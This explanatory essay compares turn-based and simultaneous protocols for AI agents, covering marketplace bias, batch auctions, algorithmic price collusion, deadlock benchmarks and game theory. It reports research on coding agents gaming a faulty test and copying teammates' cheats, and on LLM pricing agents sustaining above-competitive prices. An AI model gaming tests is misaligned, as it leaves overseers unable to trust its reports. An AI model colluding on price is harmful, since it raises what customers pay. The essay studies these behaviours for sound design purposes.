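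Customers' agents picked the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal without waiting for another. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It picked the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% of the time compared with 13.3%).

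Taking the first offer harms the customer only if another offer is better. If prices are spread evenly between 8 and 12 dollars, the first offer costs 10 dollars on average and the cheapest of three costs 9. A customer who values the meal at 20 dollars then loses about a tenth of the possible benefit by not waiting. The loss could become much larger once sellers notice, because a fast seller has little reason to charge much less than 20 dollars to an agent that never compares offers. The simulated businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales, so the experiments don't show how large the loss would become.

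An experiment by Bansal and colleagues provides some indirect evidence of lost value. When they gave customers' agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that a longer list leads the agents to have more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early proposal.

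A marketplace could hold all proposals for thirty seconds and then deliver them together, so that no offer arrives early. The same study suggests this would remedy the bias in GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured early offers but chose each position about equally often among three identical businesses in a list of search results. Weaker models would also need the list shuffled, since Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B picked the third restaurant 57.1% of the time.

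### Trading in batches

Financial exchanges have faced the same problem for longer. Most process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this is a design flaw that competition between traders will not fix.

A trader might have a standing offer to sell a share at 100 dollars when public news raises its value to 101. The seller rushes to cancel, and rivals rush to buy at the old price. If nine rivals react as quickly as the seller, then nine times in ten one of them buys the share before the seller can cancel. None of them knows anything the seller doesn't. Sellers have to charge all their customers more to cover such losses, and every trader has to keep paying for faster equipment.

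Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders for a short interval and then settling them together in a sealed-bid auction. The draft of 2013 suggests an interval of one second, and the 2015 version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* suggests a tenth of a second. The auction works in three steps:

1. During the interval, traders submit, change or cancel orders without seeing one another's new orders.
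2. At the end, the exchange finds the price at which the number of shares people want to buy matches the number others want to sell.
3. All trades in that batch take place at that price.

A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the others now benefits only if news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens with one piece of news in a thousand. If several rivals catch an out-of-date offer, they must outbid each other, which pushes the price towards 101 and protects the seller.

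In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. Batches give every program time to process the result of one batch before the next. That matters more for agents built from language models, which can take seconds or minutes to respond.

Batching replaces a race with a simultaneous game, which is usually harder to analyse. But in a large market a single trader has little influence on the common price, so bidding what the share is worth is close to the best strategy. An analyst therefore doesn't have to work out how everyone will randomise. This no longer holds with only two or three sellers, because each can affect the price.

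### Does setting prices in turn raise them?

Sellers may do better by not competing. If two firms sell the same product and set their prices once, simultaneously, the textbook prediction is that the price falls to the cost of production, because each firm would undercut any higher price the other set.

Moving in turn can raise prices even when firms meet only once. For example, suppose two shops have no costs and ten loyal customers each. Twenty other people buy from whichever shop is cheaper, and nobody will pay more than a dollar. If shop 1 charges 80 cents, shop 2 charges 79 and gets all twenty, so shop 1 might as well charge its loyal customers the full dollar. Shop 2 then charges 99 cents, and together the shops take in 39.70 dollars.

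If they set prices simultaneously, neither knows which price it has to undercut. Both randomise, and each expects to take in only 10 dollars. Turns therefore nearly double what customers pay. (Shop 1 would also earn 10 dollars by charging everyone a third of a dollar, too low for shop 2 to gain by undercutting it, so high prices aren't inevitable.)

Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023), in *Sequential Price Setting*, studied a standard model of this sort. When firms move in sequence, the model's only symmetric equilibrium is for all of them to charge the monopoly price, which is the price a single seller would choose. The paper's laboratory experiment with people strongly supported the main predictions, although a noticeable minority of players set low prices.

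*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) analyses two firms that take turns setting their prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods, and each firm reacts only to the other's current price. In one example, both firms charge the monopoly price and earn 4.5 each per period. If one firm undercuts the other by one price step, it earns 8 in that period. The other firm then cuts its price further, so the first sells nothing in the next period. If the first firm then raises its price again, it sells nothing in the third period either, so it earns 8 over three periods instead of 13.5.

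Prices can also move in cycles, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price back up. If firms are patient, each earns at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit in any symmetric equilibrium. Firms that set prices simultaneously and ignore the past earn almost nothing.

Maskin and Tirole also let the firms choose their timing, and the firms ended up alternating because simultaneous pricing was so unprofitable. A regulator who wants simultaneous prices would therefore have to enforce them.

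The comparison changes if firms can remember earlier rounds. With an unlimited number of rounds, firms that price simultaneously can also keep prices at the monopoly level by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails in that round and therefore in every earlier one, so the theory predicts competitive prices throughout. Firms that alternate can still keep prices above the competitive level if the last round is far enough away. People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. *Price dynamics and collusion under short-run price commitments* (Leufkens and Peeters, 2011) found that temporarily fixed prices raised profits when the game ended at random, but had no significant effect when the ending was fixed.

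### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Programs can learn such behaviour without instructions to collude. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Two such programs took turns choosing from seven prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive level and neither program could do better by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs, the programs shared the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one of these programs to cut its price, the other retaliated, and the cut was unprofitable.

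Klein's "competitive level" is itself high, at about 49% of the monopoly profit, and comes from the least profitable of Maskin and Tirole's price cycles. The effect of the whole set-up is larger than Klein's comparison suggests if it is measured against the near-zero profits of simultaneous pricing without memory.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found collusion without turns. Their Q-learning programs set prices simultaneously and could see both firms' prices from the previous period. Profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the programs had no memory, most of this gain disappeared. So programs don't need to alternate to collude, because remembering one period can be enough. Calvano and colleagues also doubt that turns are realistic, because software can change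 a price at any moment.

Learning was slow in these simulations. With typical settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. Real markets still give some cause for concern. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

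Klein suggested a remedy: make firms update their prices at exactly the same time and stop the programs from using past prices. Later work makes this look doubtful. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learning programs change prices at random times and varied how often both changed together. Programs with no memory ended up at high prices when they updated together, apparently because both could try a high price at once and find that it paid. When they updated separately, this form of collusion disappeared. (The programs of Calvano and colleagues gradually stopped experimenting. Those of Conjeaud and colleagues, in the version without memory, never did, which may explain the different results.)

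What the programs could see mattered as much as when they moved:

| What each program knows about the other's price | Effect of updating at separate, random times |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collusion disappears |
| Its average since the program's own last update | Collusion appears only if most updates coincide |
| Its current level | Collusion mostly survives |

The last row fits Maskin and Tirole's theory. They say their results also hold if firms commit to prices for random lengths of time, as long as each firm reacts to the other's current price.

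Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch law has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies point to higher prices and tacit collusion as a result. Germany published petrol prices without making stations change them together, and competition improved. The two markets differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, but it counts against simultaneous updates as a way of preventing collusion.

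### Pricing agents built from language models

Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices at the same time. The agents didn't know how demand worked, and their prompts set how far ahead they should look. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, and in their written reasoning they stressed avoiding price wars.

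| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full data on past prices and one with less | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

In the last pairing, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The rules had them move simultaneously, so these roles came from the agents' own behaviour.

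Keppo and colleagues didn't test alternating prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which studies deep-learning agents that price simultaneously, lists sequential pricing as a natural next step. The effect of turns on language models therefore has to be inferred from theory and from how people and simpler programs behave. That evidence suggests that turns can raise prices, most clearly when sellers have no memory or meet only once. Language-model agents can read a log of past prices, so removing turns would probably do little on its own to lower prices.

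Restricting what sellers can see looks more promising. A petrol station can't show its prices to drivers without also showing them to rivals, but a marketplace for AI agents could largely hide prices from rival sellers. Sellers would send sealed offers to the buyer's agent, which would open them all at once after a fixed wait. That would also remove the reward for replying first. But sellers could more easily charge each buyer a different price, and they could still learn about their rivals by posing as customers.

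## Do turns keep groups of agents from blocking or misleading one another?

Agents that work for the same owner have less reason than rival sellers to outwit one another, but they can still block each other by holding things that others need, and one agent's bad work can mislead the rest. Turns make blocking less likely but don't rule it out, and a simple rule about what to take first can have the same effect with much less waiting. The best evidence on bad work suggests that turns could make a bad example spread faster, although it comes from experiments that never varied the order of moves.

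### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard example of blocking is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem from 1965, on which Ummels's ring of five agents is based. Forks take the place of locks, and each philosopher needs the two nearest forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, no forks remain, and each philosopher waits for a neighbour to put one down. This is a deadlock, a circle of agents in which each waits for the next. Coding agents would deadlock in the same way if each locked one file and then needed a file that the next agent had locked.

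Turns alone don't prevent deadlock. If the five philosophers act one after another and each takes the fork on the left, they deadlock on the fifth move. But turns let the fifth philosopher see the deadlock coming. Suppose everyone follows the rule "pick up a first fork only if both forks are free". A deadlock can occur only if someone picks up the last free fork as their first while a neighbour holds the other fork they need, and the rule forbids that. So the rule always prevents deadlock when the philosophers take turns. If all five act at once, they all see two free forks at the start, and if they all reach left, they deadlock even though they followed the rule.

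In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. Each agent saw which forks it held and whether the two nearest forks were free. It could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held or wait. An agent that got both forks ate a meal and then put them down automatically. In the simultaneous version, all the agents decided based on the same state of the table. In the turn-based version, each agent saw the result of the previous agent's move before deciding.

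The table shows how often five agents ended in deadlock when they couldn't send messages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agents | Episodes per version | Simultaneous | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
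| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

All five models deadlocked more often than agents that chose their moves at random when everyone moved simultaneously, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. The models did badly because they reasoned alike. In one episode with three GPT-5.2 agents, each independently decided that a consistent order would help, so each took its right fork first. Groups of three GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 19 of 20 simultaneous episodes and in none of 20 with turns. Larger groups deadlocked less often, because a deadlock requires every agent to make the same choice. With ten agents moving simultaneously, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and 17% for Llama.

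Claude did no better with turns, even though it had the information it needed. In a turn-based deadlock, the last agent to move must have taken a fork when it could see that its neighbour held the other. Claude's agents did this in 12 of 20 episodes.

The benchmark ends an episode as soon as every agent holds one fork, so no agent can notice the problem and put its fork back. The rates therefore measure how often the agents reached this state, and some of them might have got out of it. All five models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

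### What counts as a timestep

GPT-5.2 served more meals with turns than without them when each agent had the same number of chances to act. All five agents act in each timestep of the simultaneous version, but only one acts in each timestep of the turn-based version, so a full round of turns takes five timesteps. With turns, GPT-5.2 served 0.115 meals per timestep, or 0.575 per round, compared with 0.446 per timestep when the agents moved simultaneously. Counted this way, every model except Claude served more meals with turns.

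The uncorrected figure is still useful as a measure of speed, because simultaneous calls to a model can run in parallel, so a timestep takes about as long as one call in either version. Turns therefore gave most of the models more meals per call but fewer per minute.

How timesteps are counted also affects the deadlock rates. GPT-5.2's episodes lasted at most 30 timesteps, which gave five agents up to thirty moves each in the simultaneous version but only six each with turns. Simultaneous deadlocks came after about 12 moves per agent on average, twice as many as the turn-based version allowed. GPT-5.2's 0% deadlock rate with five agents taking turns is therefore weak evidence that turns prevent deadlock. The result with three agents is more convincing, because each had up to ten turns and simultaneous deadlocks came after about eight moves per agent.

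### Breaking the circle without turns

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tried to help five Gemini agents that still moved simultaneously. They ran 30 episodes for each of the first two rows and the last row, and 20 for each of the others.

| What changed | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0.15 |
| One message to neighbours with each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
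| Advice to wait now and then before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Three rounds of messages before moving | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before moving | 5% | 0.53 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Turns, for comparison | 0% | 0.06 |

Under the rule, even-numbered agents were to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. A deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side, which never happens when agents follow this rule. The rule produced about 13 times as many meals per timestep as turns did, and more than twice as many per round. The meals were less evenly shared, with a fairness score of 0.41 compared with 0.75 for turns. A score of 1 means that every agent ate equally often.

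A single message didn't help because an agent sent it along with its move. By the time the neighbours read "I will take my left fork", the fork was gone. With GPT-5.2, deadlocks rose from 25% to 65% when agents sent such messages, and the agents did what they said they would only 29% of the time. Three rounds of discussion before anyone moved gave the Gemini agents time to settle who would wait. Even if each move then took four model calls, the agents would still serve over twice as many meals in a given time as they did with turns.

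This evidence comes from one model and small samples, but the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Ordinary software could enforce it by refusing any request for a fork in the wrong order. Programmers have long done the same with locks, numbering them and requiring every program to take the lowest number first. Agents that never hold more than one lock at a time can't end up waiting for one another in a circle.

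### The price of waiting

A round of turns takes as long as all the agents' actions added together, while a simultaneous round takes only as long as the slowest agent. In *DPBench*, the average call took 1.6 seconds with GPT-5.2 and 9.2 seconds with Grok, so a round of turns among five Grok agents took about 46 seconds.

How much time simultaneous moves save depends on how much the agents' times vary. If they all take exactly t, the saving is a factor of n. If the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long, the slowest of n agents takes on average

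$$t\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\right).$$

| Number of agents | Round of turns | Simultaneous, equal times | Simultaneous, exponential times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5t | t | 2.3t |
| 16 | 16t | t | 3.4t |
| 256 | 256t | t | 6.1t |

An asynchronous protocol avoids even the wait for the slowest agent, because nobody waits for the end of a round.

A designer can keep most of this speed by imposing turns only where agents compete for something. Suppose sixteen agents each need one second to claim a task and ten minutes to do it. A round lasts about two hours and forty minutes if they take turns at everything, but only about ten minutes if they take turns just at claiming, because the last agent starts work after 16 seconds. The lock files that Carlini's coding agents used to claim tasks work similarly.

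A strict turn order can also block the group, because everyone has to wait if the agent whose turn it is crashes. Designers usually add a time limit, after which the turn passes to the next agent. But an agent that is only slow may then act just after losing its turn, and the next agent won't have seen that move.

### Messages that cross

Agents can also deadlock over messages. Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, describe a user and a server that each follow a small, fixed program. The user sends a request and waits for the answer "done". While idle, the server may find a fault in itself. It then sends an alarm and waits for the user to acknowledge it.

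Suppose the user sends the request at the same moment as the server sends the alarm, so that the messages cross. The original programs contain no instructions for this. If a designer patches them so that each side accepts the unexpected message and keeps waiting, the user will wait forever for "done" and the server for its acknowledgement. Turns would stop the messages from crossing, but the server would have to hold back its alarm until its turn came.

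A designer would like a tool that reads any two such programs and reports whether they can deadlock. Brand and Zafiropulo explain why no tool can do this in general. Each program has a fixed number of states, but the queues between them can grow without limit, and a long queue can act as memory:

1. One program, A, sends a long series of symbols to the other, B. The series represents the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory.
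2. B sends every symbol straight back.
3. A reads the symbols as they return and sends them out again, changing the few that the Turing machine would change in its next step.

Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the computation. If A and B stop communicating when the Turing machine halts, they deadlock exactly when it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every computation whether it will halt, so none can determine for every such pair of programs whether they will deadlock. Lange and Yoshida, in *On the Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping*, showed that even a restricted class of two-party programs with unlimited queues can compute anything a Turing machine can.

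Limiting the length of the queues makes deadlock decidable in principle, because the system then has finitely many possible situations. There can still be too many to check easily, since a single queue that holds up to ten messages of twenty kinds has about 10¹³ possible contents. Brand and Zafiropulo show that with two programs, it is enough to limit one of the two queues. With three or more, a single unlimited queue can make deadlock undecidable again, because the third program can relay messages around it.

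### One direction at a time

Two programs can also keep unlimited queues if they use only one at a time, as people do with walkie-talkies. Engineers call this half-duplex communication. *Comparing Channel Restrictions of Communicating State Machines* (2022) defines it roughly as requiring the queue from A to B to be empty before B sends anything to A. One side can still send many messages in a row, so half-duplex is looser than strict alternation.

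Half-duplex communication stops the queues from acting as a tape, because B has to read everything A sent before it can send anything back. A program with a fixed number of states can't store the contents of a long tape in the meantime.

It also gives an analyst a short way to describe everything that can happen. The steps of any half-duplex conversation can be put in a new order, so that each message arrives immediately after its sender sends it, without changing what either side does. The only exceptions are messages that nobody has read yet, and these all sit in one queue. The analyst therefore needs two steps:

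1. Find every pair of states that the programs can reach with both queues empty. If each program has 100 states, there are at most 10,000 pairs.
2. From each pair, work out what either program could send before the other reads anything. This depends only on the sender's own instructions.

*Towards Generalised Half-Duplex Systems* (Di Giusto, Germerie Guizouarn and Lozes, 2021) credits this result to Cécé and Finkel, whose polynomial-time methods can check whether two programs are half-duplex and whether they can always make progress. Half-duplex programs can still deadlock if both are waiting for a message, but a tool can now find every such case in advance. The programs also need a way to keep both from starting to send when the queues are empty, and a turn order is the simplest.

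With three programs, deadlock can be undecidable even if each pair uses only one direction at a time. If A sends only to B, B only to C, and C only to A, every pair meets this condition, but the messages can circulate and act as a tape again. Deadlock becomes decidable again if only one queue in the whole system may contain messages at a time, but then the other agents have to stay silent while one is talking.

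Di Giusto and colleagues propose a less restrictive condition. They call a system greedy if the steps of every run can be reordered so that each message arrives immediately after it is sent. A client, a server and a database can meet this condition while working in parallel, but two programs that write to each other before either has read anything do not. So the difficulty of analysing these systems comes from crossing messages, which agents can avoid while still working at the same time. For a fixed number of programs, a tool can check in polynomial time whether a system is greedy and, if it is, whether it can get stuck.

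All these results are about programs with a fixed, fairly small number of states. A language model's behaviour depends on its whole transcript, so an analyst can apply these results only to the order in which kinds of message may follow one another, not to the content of the messages.

### Programs made from one chart

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) gets around the undecidability by generating the agents' programs instead of checking existing ones. In a message sequence chart, each participant is a vertical line and each message is an arrow between two lines. An agent's steps are ordered from top to bottom along its line. Steps on different lines have no fixed order unless a chain of messages connects them.

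The designer writes one workflow for the whole group. In an example by Bollig and colleagues, a planner makes a plan and decides whether a human should review it. If so, the reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. Either way, an executor carries out the plan and sends its result to the orchestrator, which combines whatever it has received into a final answer.

A program then derives separate instructions for each agent by keeping only the steps that involve that agent. These steps alone don't show the orchestrator whether the planner asked for a review, so if the executor's result arrives first, the orchestrator can't determine whether to wait for a critique. The instructions therefore also make each agent report any choice it makes to every other agent that takes part in either branch. When the planner asks for a review, it notifies the orchestrator, which then waits for the critique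 before reading the result.

No method can avoid such messages in every case. For example, if A tosses a coin until it lands tails and B has to do one piece of work per toss, A has to tell B after every toss whether to continue, because B can't see the coin. With n agents, each choice needs at most n − 1 extra messages.

Bollig and colleagues proved two things about the generated programs, and the proof checker Lean has verified both. First, apart from the extra messages, the agents' complete runs are exactly those that the workflow allows. Second, any partial run can be finished, so the agents never reach a point where all of them are waiting. The proofs cover every workflow written in the language, provided the data types match, so the same guarantees hold for workflows that a planning model writes while the system is running.

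The agents don't have to take turns. The reviewer and the executor can work at the same time because they don't send each other messages. The designer imposes an order only where one step depends on another.

The guarantee covers who sends what kind of message to whom. It says nothing about whether the content is true, and the reviewer can send "looks good" about a terrible plan. Bollig and colleagues treat every model call, tool call and human decision as a closed box that returns an answer of the right type. This leaves several ways for the group to fail:

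- A call may never return. If two agents lock files from inside their tool calls, they can deadlock like the philosophers, because the file locks don't appear in the chart.
- A loop may never end. The proof shows that a run can always finish, but if a model decides whether to go around again, it may keep saying yes.
- The workflow itself may be unwise. In the example above, the executor can carry out the plan before the human has finished reviewing it.

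A designer who thinks of the last of these can easily fix it by making the workflow require the human's approval before the executor starts. The derived programs keep that order.

### What a common standard settles

Agents with different owners may not agree on a single workflow, so they need a common standard for messages. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. One agent, the client, sends a message. The other replies directly or opens a task, which has a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". "Input required" hands the turn back to the client, so a single task can look much like a turn-based conversation.

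A2A doesn't set an order across tasks. A client can have several tasks running at once, and an agent can be the client in one task while doing the work in another. Suppose agents A and B are each doing a task for the other, and each waits for the other to finish first. Both tasks follow the standard, but neither will ever finish. The standard leaves it to designers to prevent such deadlocks with a workflow, a time limit or a rule about who may ask whom for help.

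### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent that can see earlier moves can avoid a collision, but it can also copy a mistake. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

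Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a file with the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. The file labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

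Those two groups may have been working on different problems, and some problems lead to more cheating than others. In later experiments, Vaid therefore planted the record and changed one thing at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

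Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Even when a cheat is labelled "rejected", other agents can see from it how to pass the test.

Cheating also spread between agents that could see only part of the group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, including one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

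In all of Vaid's teams and networks, agents saw work from earlier rounds but never from the current one. Because Vaid did not vary the order of moves, the experiments can't show directly what turns would do, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose sixteen agents share a record, and each cheats with probability 1/3 if the record is empty, close to the rate Vaid found in the first round. If they all submit at once in the first round, about 5 cheat.

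Now suppose the 16 agents submit in turn, the record updates after each submission, and 94% of agents cheat once the record contains an accepted cheat. If seeing honest work before then has no effect on them, about 13 cheat in the first round. If it lowers their chance of cheating to 4%, about 8 cheat on average, but the number depends heavily on the first agent. If that agent cheats, an average of 14 of the other 15 do too, compared with only about 4 if it doesn't. On either assumption, turns lead to more cheating in the first round.

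Simultaneous submission only postpones copying, since everyone can read the record before the second round. The delay is still useful because it gives an overseer sixteen independent answers from the first round, of which probably only a minority are cheats. If the agents take turns in that round instead, most of the answers may be copies of a single cheat, so their agreement is weak evidence that the solution is right.

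Seeing earlier messages can also protect agents. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label in the record. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts any work. This inference is plausible, but the experiment varied the label and not the timing of the warning.

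For a group of coding agents, when the system checks the work probably matters more than the order in which the agents act. The agents can submit their work at the same time without seeing one another's. The system can then run tests that the agents haven't seen, as Vaid recommends, and collect any warnings before it labels anything "accepted". Removing rejected cheats from the record may also help, because agents can't copy code they never see, but Vaid didn't test this.

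## Can a simultaneous protocol be analysed without forcing turns?

An analyst can study a model in which coding agents take turns while the real agents keep submitting their work simultaneously. No real agent has to wait or gets to submit last, because the order exists only in the model. But the futures-market case showed that such a model can give the wrong answer about the real system, so the analyst needs a theorem that connects the two. Several such theorems exist, and which one applies depends on whether the agents are opponents, teammates or ordinary programs.

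### Two models, one with each player first

Take a zero-sum game G with simultaneous moves, and build two turn-based versions with the same states, moves and payoffs. In G₁, player 1 shows its move first in every round. In G₂, player 2 does. Then

$$\mathrm{val}(G_1)\;\le\;\mathrm{val}(G)\;\le\;\mathrm{val}(G_2).$$

The proof compares what the players know:

1. When player 1 chooses in G₁, it knows about earlier rounds but not about player 2's current move. The same is true in G, so player 1 has the same strategies in both games.
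2. Player 2 knows more in G₁, because it sees player 1's current move. It can ignore this, so every strategy it has in G is also available in G₁, along with many others.
3. Fix a strategy σ for player 1. Player 2 picks the most damaging reply from a larger set in G₁, so σ guarantees at least as much in G as in G₁.
4. This holds for every σ, so the best guarantee is at least as high in G. Swapping the players gives the other inequality.

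Sometimes the two bounds meet. Suppose a service has the following chances of surviving a round:

| | Attacker probes | Attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender patches** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Defender scans** | 0.95 | 0.60 |

If the defender moves first and the attacker can see its move, the defender patches, the attacker exploits, and the service survives with probability 0.8. If the attacker moves first, it still exploits, because probing would let the defender scan and raise the probability to 0.95. The defender then patches, and the probability is again 0.8. The value of the simultaneous game lies between these two values, so it is also 0.8. If the service has to survive ten rounds, both turn-based models give 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the analyst doesn't have to solve a simultaneous game.

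In other games the bounds don't narrow down the simultaneous value. Suppose an attacker picks one of 100 servers, a guard picks k servers to watch, and the attack succeeds if the guard isn't watching the chosen server. For any k from 1 to 99, the attacker's chance of success is 0 if the guard sees its choice before moving, and 1 if it sees the guard's choice first. The simultaneous value is 1 − k/100, which both sides can guarantee by choosing at random. It is 0.99 when the guard watches one server and 0.01 when it watches 99, but the bounds are 0 and 1 in both cases.

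The lower bound can be useful by itself. The network defender from the intrusion game can limit the damage to 5 units per round even if the attacker sees which program is running. A designer who can tolerate 6 units needs no further analysis. Step 3 implies that the defender can also use its strategy from that model unchanged in the real system. In a finite game with a parity condition, this strategy is a plain table of moves, and the gap between the bounds is the most the defender could gain by replacing it with a randomised one.

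The lower bound also holds if player 2 sometimes sees player 1's move early, perhaps because a message arrives ahead of time. Player 2 still knows no more than it does in G₁, so player 1 can still guarantee the value of G₁, or come arbitrarily close to it.

But the models must contain the same moves as the real system. The turn-based model of the three service providers left out some of the user's moves, such as approaching all three at once, so it didn't give a valid bound.

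### A turn-based model that handles hide-or-run

The bounds are also 0 and 1 for hide-or-run. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a more elaborate turn-based model that gives the right answer for this game. For any finite game with a parity condition, the model can be used to determine whether player 1 can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

In this method, a short exchange replaces each simultaneous move. Player 1 names some of its own moves and claims that they deal with some of player 2's moves. Player 2 can test this claim by playing one of those moves, or it can ask about its remaining moves. If it asks, player 1 has to add moves that it would play much more rarely in the real game.

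Bertrand first names "hide", which works if Ada throws, because he can get home once she has wasted her snowball. Ada asks what he will do if she waits, and he adds "run". No moves remain, so the model gives the correct result, that he can get home with probability as close to 1 as he likes.

The model can be used to answer only this one question. The answer would be "no" for the attacker facing a guard who watches one server in a hundred, even though the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. The model can also become very large. If both players have five moves at a state, the exchange that replaces that state can have tens of thousands of states.

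### Simultaneous moves that behave like turns

At some states the order of moves makes no difference whatever the players want. Bordais and colleagues identify them by looking at the table of possible results, which they call a game form, before anyone has said which results are good for whom. In this example, a supervisor and a worker act at the same moment:

| | Worker submits changes | Worker discards changes |
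|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor halts the job** | job stopped | job stopped |
| **Supervisor lets it run** | changes merged | changes dropped |

Each result can be assigned as a win to one player or the other. A game form is determined if, for every such assignment, either some row contains only wins for the row player or some column contains only wins for the column player.

The supervisor's table is determined. If "job stopped" is a win for the supervisor, the supervisor can win by choosing the top row. If "job stopped" and at least one of the other two results are wins for the worker, the worker can win by choosing that other result's column. Otherwise, both results in the bottom row are wins for the supervisor, who can win by choosing that row.

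The next table is not determined:

| | Agent 2 edits file 1 | Agent 2 edits file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 edits file 1** | clash | no clash |
| **Agent 1 edits file 2** | no clash | clash |

If agent 1 wins when the two agents clash and agent 2 wins when they don't, the game is matching pennies, and neither agent has a move that wins whatever the other does.

When only one player has a choice, the table has a single row or a single column and is always determined. Turn-taking is therefore a special case, but determined tables go further. One of the abstract examples from Bordais and colleagues can be read as two agents who each veto one of three plans, simultaneously:

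| | B vetoes plan 1 | B vetoes plan 2 | B vetoes plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A vetoes plan 1** | plan 2 | plan 3 | plan 2 |
| **A vetoes plan 2** | plan 3 | plan 3 | plan 1 |
| **A vetoes plan 3** | plan 2 | plan 1 | plan 1 |

If two agents veto different plans out of three, the remaining plan goes ahead. If they veto the same plan, a fixed rule picks one of the other two. When each plan is liked by exactly one agent, one of the agents likes at least two. That agent can veto the third and be sure of a plan it likes, so the table of outcomes is determined even though neither agent controls the result alone.

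Bordais and colleagues proved that if the table at every state is determined, the whole game behaves like a turn-based one. In a game without chance, one player has a pure winning strategy for any Borel winning condition. In a finite game with chance and a parity condition, both players have pure, memoryless optimal strategies. The value is the same as in the turn-based version, whichever player goes first.

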